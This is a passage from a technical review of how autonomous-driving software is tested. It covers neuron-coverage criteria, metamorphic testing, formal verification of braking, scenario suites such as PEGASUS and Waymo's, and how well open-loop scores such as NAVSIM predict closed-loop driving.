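Neural Coverage (NLC), a later criterion introduced in 2023, uses no threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example that NLC is not a proper coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, which have a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, so coverage falls.

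NLC's designers suggested ignoring any test that lowers the NLC value, but the final value then depends on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if the small outputs come first and 100 if the large ones do. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower the result by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers have no target value at which to stop.

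Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) combines several criteria in one tool, partly because practitioners find the separate research prototypes hard to use. One criterion is the mutation score, the share of deliberately altered copies of a network that a test set can distinguish from the original. Another is input distribution coverage, which counts combinations of features that a second network has learned from images. According to Kim and colleagues, it correlates strongly with fault detection. These measures could help a tester choose which of a million images to label first, but a tester cannot determine the car's failure rate from a high score on any of them.

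### Deciding what counts as a failure

Even a well-chosen image cannot serve as a test without an oracle, a way to decide whether the output is correct, and steering rarely has a single right answer. If a human driver turned the wheel 10 degrees at a bend, 9 or 11 degrees might have been equally good. A tester who allows a two-degree difference will fail harmless variations on a wide road and may pass dangerous variations on a narrow road.

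Pei and colleagues compared networks with one another so that they did not need to know the right answer for each input. If two networks turn left and a third turns right given the same input, at least one is probably wrong. This method cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues considered such mistakes unlikely because developers usually train networks independently. The experiments on separately written programs that Littlewood and Strigini reviewed give some reason to doubt this, since some inputs were difficult for every program.

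Metamorphic testing needs only one network and no right answer. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect, and checks the relation between the two outputs. For example, the same road in rain should produce similar steering. If f(x) is the steering angle for a photograph x, and r(x) is the photograph with rain added, the test passes when

|f(x) − f(r(x))| ≤ ε,

where ε is a tolerance such as two degrees. One unlabelled photograph can produce many tests, with rain, snow, blur or a slight rotation. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe two tools of this kind. DeepTest applies geometric changes such as rotation to images for steering networks, while DeepRoad uses a generative network to repaint road scenes in other weather, and exposed faulty behaviour that had not shown up before.

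A network that is consistently wrong can pass these tests. Policy A from the lane example would pass them all if it pointed too far left in both sunshine and rain. A failed test can also mislead, because the artificial rain may have hidden lane markings that real rain would leave visible.

Sometimes the relation is wrong. A careful driver slows down in heavy rain, so a test that required the same speed as in dry weather would penalise good driving. The tester could instead require the car to go no faster in rain than in dry weather, but a car that slowed only from 100 to 99 km/h would pass. Comparisons of single images are also open-loop tests, so they have the limits already described.

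### Sifakis's case for a coverage theory

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on automatic verification, argues that there is no scientific basis for asserting that a robotaxi is safe, because self-driving cars lack a theory of test coverage. In Xiao (2026), *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* ("A conversation with Turing Award winner Sifakis"), he says that testing any engineered system requires a theory that shows when the tests have covered every possible dangerous situation, and that conventional software has one. Asked about American claims of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident, he dismissed them as technically meaningless unless developers relate the simulated miles to real ones and state the weather, roads and vehicles involved. Sifakis has an interest in the matter as chief scientific adviser to a research centre at Caocao, a Chinese ride-hailing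 company that plans to have 100,000 robotaxis by 2030.

*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) proposes the criterion that two sets of tests with the same coverage should give about the same estimate of how well the system meets the property under test. Total mileage fails this criterion because results over the same distance depend on the mix of driving conditions. Neuron coverage also seems to do badly, since it correlates only weakly with defects.

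They propose instead to test three kinds of situation separately: following a road, merging into traffic that has priority, and crossing a junction. For each, they use the car's braking and acceleration to calculate the critical configurations, in which the car has only just enough room to proceed safely. They argue that a car that passes these should also pass the easier ones, which greatly reduces the number of tests. This also helps with the oracle problem, because every test has at least one safe solution, so the autopilot could have avoided any crash that occurs.

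They applied the method to four open-source autopilots, Apollo, Autoware and those of the Carla and LGSVL simulators, and found major defects in all of them, including accidents and traffic violations. Many of the defects depended on precise combinations of position and speed that random simulation would rarely produce. This is good evidence for the rigorous tradition. Finding that a car misjudges a particular gap when merging gives a developer a specific fault to repair, which a large total of uneventful miles does not.

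Extending these results to a whole journey requires a proof that a car that is safe in each successive situation is safe along the entire route. For this proof, Li and colleagues rely on an earlier paper, which assumes that the traffic rules divide responsibility neatly. In the interview with Xiao, Sifakis estimated that driving involves about 15 manoeuvres. He said that engineers can verify each one separately but must then verify the combinations, which is harder.

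The method also relies on assumptions that suit hand-written planners better than learned ones. A planner with an explicit distance threshold that yields to a car 40 metres away will also yield to one 30 metres away, other things being equal. A network might yield at 40 and not at 30, so one that passes the hardest test may still fail easier ones. The tests also give the autopilot a correct list of nearby vehicles, signals and speeds, which perception would normally supply, but an end-to-end policy has no point at which to insert such a list.

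Sifakis's conclusion is too strong for miles driven on real roads. The 275-million-mile calculation requires only that the software stay unchanged and that future driving resemble the test, so it doesn't need a list of dangerous situations. The objection is stronger for simulated miles, because the developer chooses the mix of situations and the simulator may omit some dangers.

### What a proof covers

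Formal verification goes further than testing by proving mathematically that a model of a system has some property for every input in a stated range. Li and colleagues consider this virtually impossible for a complete driving system, because traffic is complex and perception is a black box, but engineers can do it for simpler parts.

Suppose a car travels at speed v, takes ρ seconds to react and then brakes with constant deceleration b. It stops within

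vρ + v²/(2b).

At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 10 + 25 = 35 metres. We can prove in a few lines that a controller which always brakes by the stopping distance for its speed will never hit a stationary obstacle, at any speed, but no finite number of test runs could establish this.

The proof assumes that the controller knows the true distance. If perception overestimates it by 10%, the car reacts at 31.8 metres instead of 35 and hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. A designer who knows that the error never exceeds 10% can restore the guarantee by making the car react at a measured 38.5 metres. If perception misses the obstacle entirely, no extra margin helps, and the car hits it at full speed even though the theorem remains true.

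A guarantee for the whole car therefore needs a bound on perception errors, including how often the system misses an object and how late it detects one. Hawkins's figure of 95% of frames is such a bound, and the evidence for it comes from a sample of images. To show that perception misses an obstacle less than once in 10 million miles, a tester again needs 30 million miles without a miss under the 3/r formula, however rigorous the proof about braking is.

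Engineers can also prove limited properties of the network itself. Hawkins used DeepCert, which combines testing with formal verification, to show that the chosen stop-sign detector kept its required score as artificial haze increased to 0.5 on DeepCert's scale. To establish that the detector copes with fog at least as well as a competent human driver, as Hawkins wanted, engineers also need evidence that the artificial haze resembles fog and a measurement of how well people see stop signs in it.

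Formal methods also suit simple checkers like the one Koopman describes. For robots trained by reinforcement learning, Kolhar recommends specifying what the policy must never do, whatever solutions it finds. A limit on a robot arm's force suits this approach because a sensor in the joint can measure the force and simple software can cut the power. A rule such as "never touch a person" would still depend on perception. For cars, *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement, in which a formally specified monitor checks a learned component while it runs.

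## What scenario test suites have been shown to establish

Neither proofs nor road miles can show before a release that a learned driving system is safe, so developers rely heavily on scenario suites, fixed collections of dangerous situations that they run mostly in simulation. A suite is good for exposing particular faults and for showing when a new release has reintroduced one, but it is a much weaker basis for claims about how often the car will crash.

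### From one sentence to 100,000 runs

Engineers usually start with a functional scenario, which describes a situation in words, such as "a slower car cuts in ahead on the motorway". They turn it into a logical scenario by choosing the quantities that can vary, called parameters, and giving each a range. A concrete scenario has a single value for each parameter, so a simulator can run it. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) traces these levels to the German research project PEGASUS. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains that a test case also needs a test oracle.

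A logical scenario for the cut-in might have five parameters:

| Parameter | Range | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the tested car | 80 to 125 km/h | 5 km/h |
| How much slower the other car is | 0 to 45 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Gap when the other car enters the lane | 5 to 50 m | 5 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 1 to 5.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Other car's braking afterwards | 0 to 9 m/s² | 1 m/s² |

With ten values for each of the five parameters, there are 100,000 concrete scenarios. At 20 seconds per run, one computer simulating in real time needs 23 days to run them all. Adding rain at ten intensities makes a million runs, which take 231 days. Adding a second vehicle with its own position, speed and braking, at ten values each, brings the total to a billion runs, which take 634 years. A thousand computers would still need more than seven months for this one situation.

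Developers therefore run a small selection, and the value of the suite depends on how they choose it.

### PEGASUS and Waymo

The PEGASUS project ran from January 2016 to June 2019 with funding from Germany's economics ministry, according to the web page *PEGASUS* by DLR, a participating research institute. Carmakers including Audi and Opel joined it to agree on methods for approving automated cars. Its example system was a "highway chauffeur" that drives at up to 130 km/h, follows traffic through jams and changes lanes (PEGASUS, 2019). The partners collected traffic data in a shared database and derived parameters and test specifications from it.

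The PEGASUS partners could not run every test on real roads or validate the simulator as a whole. On a project poster, Groh, Wagner and colleagues propose running individual scenarios both on the road and in simulation, then using simulation to vary those whose results agree. Bosch's final report, *PEGASUS-Schlussbericht*, presents the project's outcome as a method for producing evidence to support a vehicle's release. PEGASUS thus gave the industry a common procedure, not a measurement of how often a particular car fails.

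Waymo has applied a similar procedure to a driverless service. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Waymo employees Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) describe the test suite the company ran before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The suite covers only situations in which another road user does something surprising and the car must respond urgently, such as when a driver runs a red light. Waymo tests for sensor failures and other equipment faults separately.

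Waymo's engineers listed combinations of road users, manoeuvres and road layouts, and compared the list with crash databases and recordings of near-crashes. They then looked for differences between the new cities and Chandler, the Phoenix suburb where the company already operated. Groups of more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times more likely in San Francisco. Scooter and skateboard riders passing close and fast were 17 times more frequent in the new areas. The engineers added scenarios to cover these differences, including one in which a pedestrian jumps from the back of a delivery truck.

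Most of the simulations use sensor data from encounters staged on a test track with drivers and dummies. Engineers can change the other road users' speeds or positions to make a collision more likely.

The test oracle is a comparison with a model of a sober human driver who is always watching the danger. The model tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses the best result. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it took the role of the driver responding to someone else's mistake. A release passes if it has no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model in each of 35 groups of related scenarios and in the totals for two classes of road user. The suite had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with pedestrians or cyclists. The release passed, but Kusano and colleagues do not give the number of collisions.

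### What a fixed suite does well

Waymo's suite gives repeatable results. When engineers ran the same software through it about ten times, a group's collision score nearly always changed by no more than 1.5% of the number of scenarios in the group. Road tests are not repeatable in this way, because no two drives contain the same traffic. A suite can also present a hazard on demand, such as a driver running a red light at high speed, which a test fleet might wait months to encounter.

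Outsiders could audit such a suite too. Waymo's tracking system links each concrete scenario to a written specification and to the broader category it represents, and a reviewer approves the choice of parameters. Someone who disagrees with a parameter range can find it and ask for more runs.

The suite also catches regressions, meaning things that an earlier release did better. In one group of scenarios with pedestrians crossing, a new Waymo release had more simulated collisions than its predecessor, and engineers had to decide whether this was a fault. They found that the old release had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. They judged the new behaviour more cautious, and it still met the criterion, so they made no changes.

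Waymo's engineers avoid adding many scenarios that the human model handles easily or cannot handle at all, because these do not help to distinguish good drivers from bad ones. The suite may therefore miss mistakes that a learned system makes but almost no human would, such as failing to detect a pedestrian in plain view. Waymo relies on other methods, including simulated drives through recorded traffic, to find such mistakes.

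### From simulation to the track

A pass in simulation is useful only if the real car would pass too. For each new driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software. It requires the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track, so that any error is on the cautious side. The track tests use soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, which the car can hit safely. They give much less evidence about the 52% of scenarios in which the danger is another vehicle.

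Fremont, Kim and colleagues published a run-by-run comparison in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They built a digital copy of a Californian test track and simulated a car turning right as a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They varied the pedestrian's starting time, the distance walked before stopping, and the length of the hesitation. The car ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source autopilot with learned perception. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

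About 2% of the 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The team chose seven cases to test on the track: two that were unsafe in simulation, three that were safe but close to unsafe, and two that were comfortably safe. The track tests used a real car and a dummy on a moving platform. Eight people spent half a day setting up the equipment and another half-day on the runs.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
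|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe | 15 | 1 |

If simulation results were unrelated to track results, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. This is good evidence that simulation can help a team decide where to look for failures. The recordings also helped with diagnosis, pointing to one failure of perception, one of prediction and four of planning.

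The results are much weaker evidence that a scenario passed in simulation is safe for the real car. Even if the 15 runs are independent, one failure is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 28%. The failure was a near miss, with the distance shrinking to 1.94 metres, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

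### Between the tested values

Testers who run only some combinations have to assume that the results also hold for the combinations in between. For a simple controller, they can check this by calculation. Suppose the tested car is 35 km/h faster than the car cutting in, and its controller always waits one second and then brakes at 6 m/s². The gap shrinks by 17.6 metres before the speeds match, so the tested car collides at gaps of 5, 10 and 15 metres and avoids a collision at gaps of 20 metres or more.

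A learned policy has no such formula, so it might brake correctly at 20 and 25 metres but not at 22, and no run in the suite would reveal the failure.

Fremont and colleagues found some evidence that a few hand-picked tests can miss unsafe behaviour. Although their scenario had only three parameters, the unsafe runs did not all lie on one side of a simple boundary. There was one main cluster, and other unsafe runs were scattered among those in which the pedestrian started late. The team saw no pattern that such tests could have revealed. With 2% of runs unsafe, ten random runs would all be safe 82% of the time.

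A repeated test can give different results. In five track runs of one case, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, partly because a person triggered the dummy by hand. Simulations with identical settings also differed, because the autopilot's timing varied. These results come from one scenario and a 2019 autopilot, so they cannot show how closely a tester must space the runs for a current end-to-end policy. Methods that search for failures can explore the gaps between runs more efficiently than a grid.

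### Scenarios missing from the suite

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) offers a rule for when to stop looking for new types of scenario. It adapts the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets someone must buy to collect every picture in a set. Each recorded situation is a packet, and its type, such as "cut-in" or "emergency braking", is the picture inside. The tester adds an imaginary type that nobody has seen, gives it a frequency p, and simulates random draws until every type has appeared.

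If the imaginary type is much rarer than the others, the number of samples needed is close to 3/p, where p is the type's share of all situations. This is the same formula as for failure-free miles, and it gives about 3,000 samples for a type that makes up one situation in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. In an invented motorway example with 45 known types and 50,000 samples, Hauer and colleagues calculate that 46,561 samples are enough to rule out an unseen type as common as one in 10,000. Ruling out one in 100,000 takes 512,982 samples in their simulation (the short formula gives about 460,500), so the tester would have to keep collecting.

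A type of situation that makes up one in 100,000 of those a car meets is not very rare in traffic. If a car meets one situation per mile, it will meet that type about 1,000 times in 100 million miles, the distance in which human drivers cause roughly one death.

The calculation also limits the frequency of each unseen type separately, so many rarer types could together make up a noticeable share of driving. To limit their combined share, a tester could freeze the list of types and classify a fresh batch of recordings. If 30,000 independent situations contained no new type, the tester could claim with 95% confidence that unlisted types together make up fewer than one in 10,000 situations. Both claims apply only to the kind of driving that the recordings represent. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains.

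The amount of data needed to rule out an unseen scenario type depends on how finely the types are defined. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, trained a network to sort about 14,000 three-second clips of German motorway traffic into categories. To rule out an unseen category as common as one in 1,000, they needed 3,853 samples with 64 categories and 29,986 with 128. Their clips were therefore more than enough for 64 categories but less than half of what 128 required.

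Roßberg and colleagues say this contradicts Hauer's finding that the number of types does not matter. But Hauer and colleagues got the same result when some known types were very rare, so the disagreement is smaller than this suggests. Neither method can determine how fine the categories should be. A coarse list is easier to complete, but it may put a gentle lane change and a violent one in the same category.

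Waymo has more direct evidence of missing scenarios. Its engineers reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on road tests in which another road user caused a conflict and the safety driver took over. Waymo's test suite did not cover 106 of these collisions (25%). In 46 of those 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unfamiliar way. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but only a review of later events could show how many gaps remained.

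### A mix unlike real traffic

Suppose a suite contains 1,000 tests in which another car cuts in and 1,000 in which another driver runs a red light. Release A crashes in ten of the cut-in tests and release B in ten of the red-light tests, so both pass 99.5% of the suite. If cut-ins are 100 times more common on the road and the tests are typical of their type, release A will crash 100 times more often than release B.

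Testers can correct for this with the kind of frequency data that Wiesbrock calls for. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write the chance of failure in a random scenario as

θ = θ₁p₁ + θ₂p₂ + … + θₙpₙ,

where pᵢ is the share of driving that belongs to type i and θᵢ is the chance of failure within that type. Most suites supply neither number. Testers choose difficult examples within each type, so the observed failure rate is not θᵢ, and Waymo's scenarios carry no weights for how often they occur. Kusano and colleagues state that their aim is not to estimate a crash rate.

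The mix also affects which faults a suite finds. Zhao and colleagues compare a suite that gives every type the same number of runs with random sampling from traffic. The table applies their model to 10,000 runs and 100 types:

| | Fault in a rare type | Fault in a common type |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic that belongs to the type | 0.01% | 20% |
| Chance of failure within the type | 5% | 0.1% |
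| Chance that random sampling finds the fault | 5% | 86% |
| Chance that the suite finds the fault | 99% | 10% |

The fault in the common type causes 40 times as many failures on the road, yet the suite will probably miss it. The suite may still be the better choice if the rare fault kills people and the common one scrapes bumpers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better.

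### A system tuned to its tests

Waymo runs its fixed suite on individual software changes and on complete releases, which helps engineers catch problems early. But repeated use of the same tests can raise the score without making the car safer. If engineers retrain a policy on 30 scenarios it failed, it may pass all 30 and still fail the same scenarios at slightly different speeds. Testers can check for this with scenarios the developers have never seen. A car that passes 99% of the familiar suite but only 93% of equally difficult new scenarios has probably been tuned to the suite.

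There is little published evidence that driving software is tuned to standard tests in this way. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) warn that fixed suites can leave faults undiscovered. They cite a car-forum discussion of a German crash test. According to the discussion's title, over-optimisation for standard tests led to worse protection at lower speeds. This example concerns crash protection, so it is only an analogy for driving decisions.

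A test can also become easier without any tuning. Hauer and colleagues describe a car that changes lanes into a gap and comes too close to another vehicle. A later version keeps a larger distance and stays in its lane, so the same test no longer contains the manoeuvre it was meant to check.

Rong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, adjust the surrounding traffic during the run so that the intended conflict still happens. If the tested car reaches a junction late, for example, the oncoming car slows down so that they still meet. With two simple rule-based drivers, scripted traffic produced the intended cut-in in an average of one case out of three, while adjusted traffic produced it in all three. The team checks whether the intended conflict happened before judging the driver. Without this check, a suite may count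 an uneventful run as a pass.

### Scenarios from crash records and generative AI

Parashar and Fan use a language model to write scenarios from US crash reports on automated cars. They started with 2,295 crashes and removed those with redacted descriptions, which left 1,911. They then kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because their simulator could reproduce these easily. That left 235, about a tenth of the original set.

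The researchers sorted the crash reports by road type, the two vehicles' movements and the presence of roadworks. Of 25 permitted combinations, 14 appeared in the data, and one of them, with both vehicles going straight at a junction, accounted for 104 crashes. The researchers then grouped the reports into 20 clusters and had the model write one scenario for each. In 17 of the 20 scenarios, all three features matched the intended combination. The tests exposed faults in a simple rule-based driver, which often hit the cones in roadworks and braked too early for other cars.

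Generating scenarios from crash reports can fill some gaps in a suite, since an engineer writing a standard braking test might not think of roadworks. But the reports cover only crashes that have already happened, and the simulator excluded most of those. The model also added details that weren't in the reports. For one cluster, the reports contained no useful information about the incident, and the model generated a plausible crash. Such a scenario may be a good test, but it isn't evidence that the situation occurs.

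Generative AI more broadly performs poorly on situations that are scarce in its training data, which are the ones a suite is most likely to lack. This is one of 27 limitations that Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) identified in their review of 91 studies, *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*.

Neither source corrects the mix of scenarios. Parashar and Fan deliberately take one scenario from each cluster, so a common kind of crash counts as much as a rare one. Restoring the original proportions would show how often each kind of crash was reported, but not how often cars were in the same situation and didn't crash.

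Generated scenarios are a more promising way to limit tuning to the test, because a tester can produce new ones for every release. In Parashar and Fan's method, the model also adjusts each scenario to the system under test, and one round of adjustment reduced the smallest gap between the vehicles in 14 of 16 cases. However, Kusano and colleagues point out that releases are hard to compare if each is tested on different scenarios. A developer could keep a fixed suite for comparisons and generate a hidden one for each release, but would then have to show that the hidden suites were equally difficult.

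## Scoring a driving system against recorded drives

Unlike a scenario suite, a log of ordinary driving contains each kind of situation in proportion to how often the car met it. The easiest way to use a log is to give the policy the sensor data from a recorded moment, let it plan a path for the next few seconds, and measure how far that path is from the one the human driver took. A computer can score thousands of scenes this way without a simulator.

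### Distance from the human's path

The usual measure is the average displacement error. If the policy plans to be at position pₜ at time t, and the human was at hₜ, the error over T points in time is

ADE = (|p₁ − h₁| + |p₂ − h₂| + … + |p_T − h_T|) / T.

Suppose the human drives straight ahead at 10 metres per second, and the policy plans to slow down slightly and drift left:

| Time | Human | Plan | Distance apart |
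|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 10 m ahead | 10 m ahead, 0.3 m left | 0.3 m |
| 2 s | 20 m ahead | 19.2 m ahead, 0.6 m left | 1.0 m |
| 3 s | 30 m ahead | 28.4 m ahead, 1.2 m left | 2.0 m |

The average displacement error is 1.1 metres. Testers then average this figure over all the scenes.

A small error does not imply good driving, partly because several paths may be safe. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) gives the example of a car that can merge left or right. If the human stayed in the middle lane, both plans end one lane's width from the human's path and get the same error, even if one lane is empty and the other contains a lorry. The lorry also can't react to the planned merge, because it repeats its recorded movements.

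Errors don't accumulate in an open-loop test either, which is why policy A, which steers half a degree too far left, looked better than policy B. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found the same problem in CARLA, a driving simulator. The study trained 45 models and compared each one's steering error on recordings with the share of trips it completed. Among the better half of the models, the strength of the correlation was only 0.39. Two models had similar errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. Adding recordings from cameras turned 30 degrees to each side raised the correlation to 0.77, probably because a car that has begun to drift sees the road from a similar angle.

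*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compares planners on nuPlan, which combines 1,300 hours of recorded driving with a simulator. Planners receive an open-loop and a closed-loop score, each from 0 to 100. The open-loop score is based mainly on the distance between the planned and recorded positions.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
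|---|---|---|
| Learned planner | 86 | 54 |
| Simple rule for following the car ahead | 38 | 77 |
| Improved rule-based planner | 42 | 92 |
| The same, with learned corrections | 84 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's path | 100 | 80 |

The simulated traffic follows a rule similar to the simple planner's, which *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) notes may give that planner an unfair advantage. But the simple planner also beat the learned one, by 76 to 50, when the other cars repeated their recorded movements. The fourth planner differs from the third only in the part of its path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car's controller ignores. Its open-loop score was twice the third's, but the car drove no better.

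### Planning without looking at the road

A policy can even get a low displacement error without any information about the road. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network whose only inputs were the car's recent positions, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error on nuScenes, a standard set of 1,000 recorded scenes, was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading camera-based system. The command also contained some information about the path the network had to predict, because it depended on where the human driver went in the next three seconds.

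In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones. VAD could no longer detect anything, but its error rose only to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed reading raised the error to 3.19 metres. VAD could rely on its speed reading because 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right.

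Counting collisions along the planned path seems a better test, but the result depends on how they are calculated. Zhai's team found that a common method, which divides the scene into half-metre squares, counted collisions on about 2% of the human drivers' own paths, although none of the drivers had hit anything.

More varied recordings make open-loop scores a better guide to closed-loop performance. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five systems on a wider range of driving, and the camera-free network came last in both open and closed loop. But VAD, which had the lowest displacement error, did not perform best in closed loop.

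### Playing out a four-second plan

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name that scores the likely result of following the plan. The policy receives real sensor data from one moment, with up to 1.5 seconds of history, and commits to a four-second path. A simulated controller then drives a simple model of the car along this path on a map seen from above, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for the scene is

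N × D × (5P + 5T + 2C) / 12.

N is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, ½ if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. D is 1 if the car stays on the road and 0 if it leaves it. P is the car's progress as a share of the distance a rule-based planner could safely cover. T is 1 if the time to collision stays above a threshold, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable.

A safe, comfortable plan that covers 80% of the possible distance scores 11/12, or 92%. The score drops to 50% if the plan brings the vehicle too close to the car ahead, and to zero if the two collide. Moving into the empty lane therefore scores much higher than moving into the lorry, but a car that stays parked can still score 7/12, or 58%.

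The benchmark also leaves out easy scenes. On unfiltered recordings, a car that kept its speed and direction constant scored 79%, compared with 91% for the human drivers. The developers removed scenes in which this simple method scored above 80%. They also removed scenes in which the human scored below 80%, many of which had faulty labels. On the remaining scenes, the simple method scored 22% and the humans 95%. A network without cameras scored 66% on the test set, compared with about 84% for the camera-based systems. The filtering makes the benchmark much better at distinguishing between policies, but its mix of scenes no longer matches ordinary traffic.

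NAVSIM's score is also not a crash rate. The test set has about 12,000 scenes, or 13 hours of driving. If a policy caused no collisions in them, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on its collision rate at one in 4,000 scenes, or about one every four and a half hours. The original version of the score also leaves out traffic lights and stop signs, and generally doesn't penalize the tested car when another vehicle hits it from behind.

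### Starting from beside the recorded path

NAVSIM gives the policy only views from the human driver's path, so it can't test whether a car that has drifted off it would recover. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, add a second stage, which became NAVSIM's second version. Before testing any policy, they use neural reconstruction to render what the cameras would have seen from points around the human driver's position four seconds later. The points are spaced every half metre sideways, up to two metres to either side, and every five metres along the road.

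The policy first plans from the real images, and a simulated car follows the plan for four seconds among traffic that reacts by a simple rule. The policy then plans again from each rendered view. Views close to where the first plan ended count most. A view at distance d from that point gets a weight of

w = exp(−d² / 2σ²), with σ² = 0.1.

Policy A would be about 70 centimetres left of the lane's centre after four seconds. If distances are in metres and all the views are level with the car, the views from 50 centimetres and one metre to the left together get about 92% of the total weight. The test therefore mainly checks whether policy A steers back when it sees the road from too far left. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by the weighted average from the second stage, so a policy has to do well in both.

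An established camera-based planner kept to its lane in 94% of the original scenes but only 45% of the scenes rendered from new viewpoints. To check whether poor image quality explained part of this drop, Cao and colleagues also rendered the original viewpoints. There, the planner's overall score fell only from 62.3 with real images to 61.0 with rendered ones. At the new viewpoints it fell to 44.2, so most of the loss came from the car's position and what happened around it.

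Across 83 planners, the two-stage score had a Pearson correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for one stage. The two-stage score needed 13 plans per scene instead of 80. But none of these planners used cameras, since nuPlan supplies the positions of all objects directly. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the rendered images are good enough for comparing camera-based policies, and Cao's team doesn't claim that the score correlates with real driving.

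The second stage covers only one step of recovery. As *LaWanle* (2026) points out, the policy sees only a view rendered in advance from a nearby position, never one that its own plan produced. Reactive simulators remove this limit by rendering each new view from wherever the policy has driven, but they need more computation.

### Comparing log scores with simulated driving

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses published results to examine whether scores from logs predict closed-loop driving. It measures closed-loop driving by scores on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA with 44 kinds of interaction, such as cut-ins and detours. A system's score on each route is the percentage it completes, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. For example, a car that finishes the route but hits a vehicle (0.6) and runs a red light (0.7)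 gets 42 out of 100.

Wang and colleagues used Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the systems. A correlation of −1 would mean that systems with lower displacement error always drove better. For seven systems, they report −0.36. Unrelated rankings would give a correlation at least this strong 43% of the time (p = 0.43). The figures in their table give a weaker correlation of about −0.14.

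NAVSIM's score did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 (p = 0.002) for eight systems:

| System | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM progress | Bench2Drive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
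| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

With only eight systems, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.5 to 0.98. NAVSIM separates weak systems from strong ones, but among the top four the correlation is only 0.6, and first and second place are reversed. Repeated runs of the same system on Bench2Drive can differ by about five points, so chance could explain some of the disagreements. The two correlations also come from different scoring rules and mostly different systems, with only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt in both sets. NAVSIM ranks these three correctly, while displacement error puts them in exactly the wrong order.

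SafeDrive has the best NAVSIM subscores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but comes fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang's team attributes the lower ranking to penalties for driving too slowly. This explanation is doubtful, because the scoring rules for these eight systems exclude such penalties from the driving score. SafeDrive also made more progress in NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both beat it on Bench2Drive.

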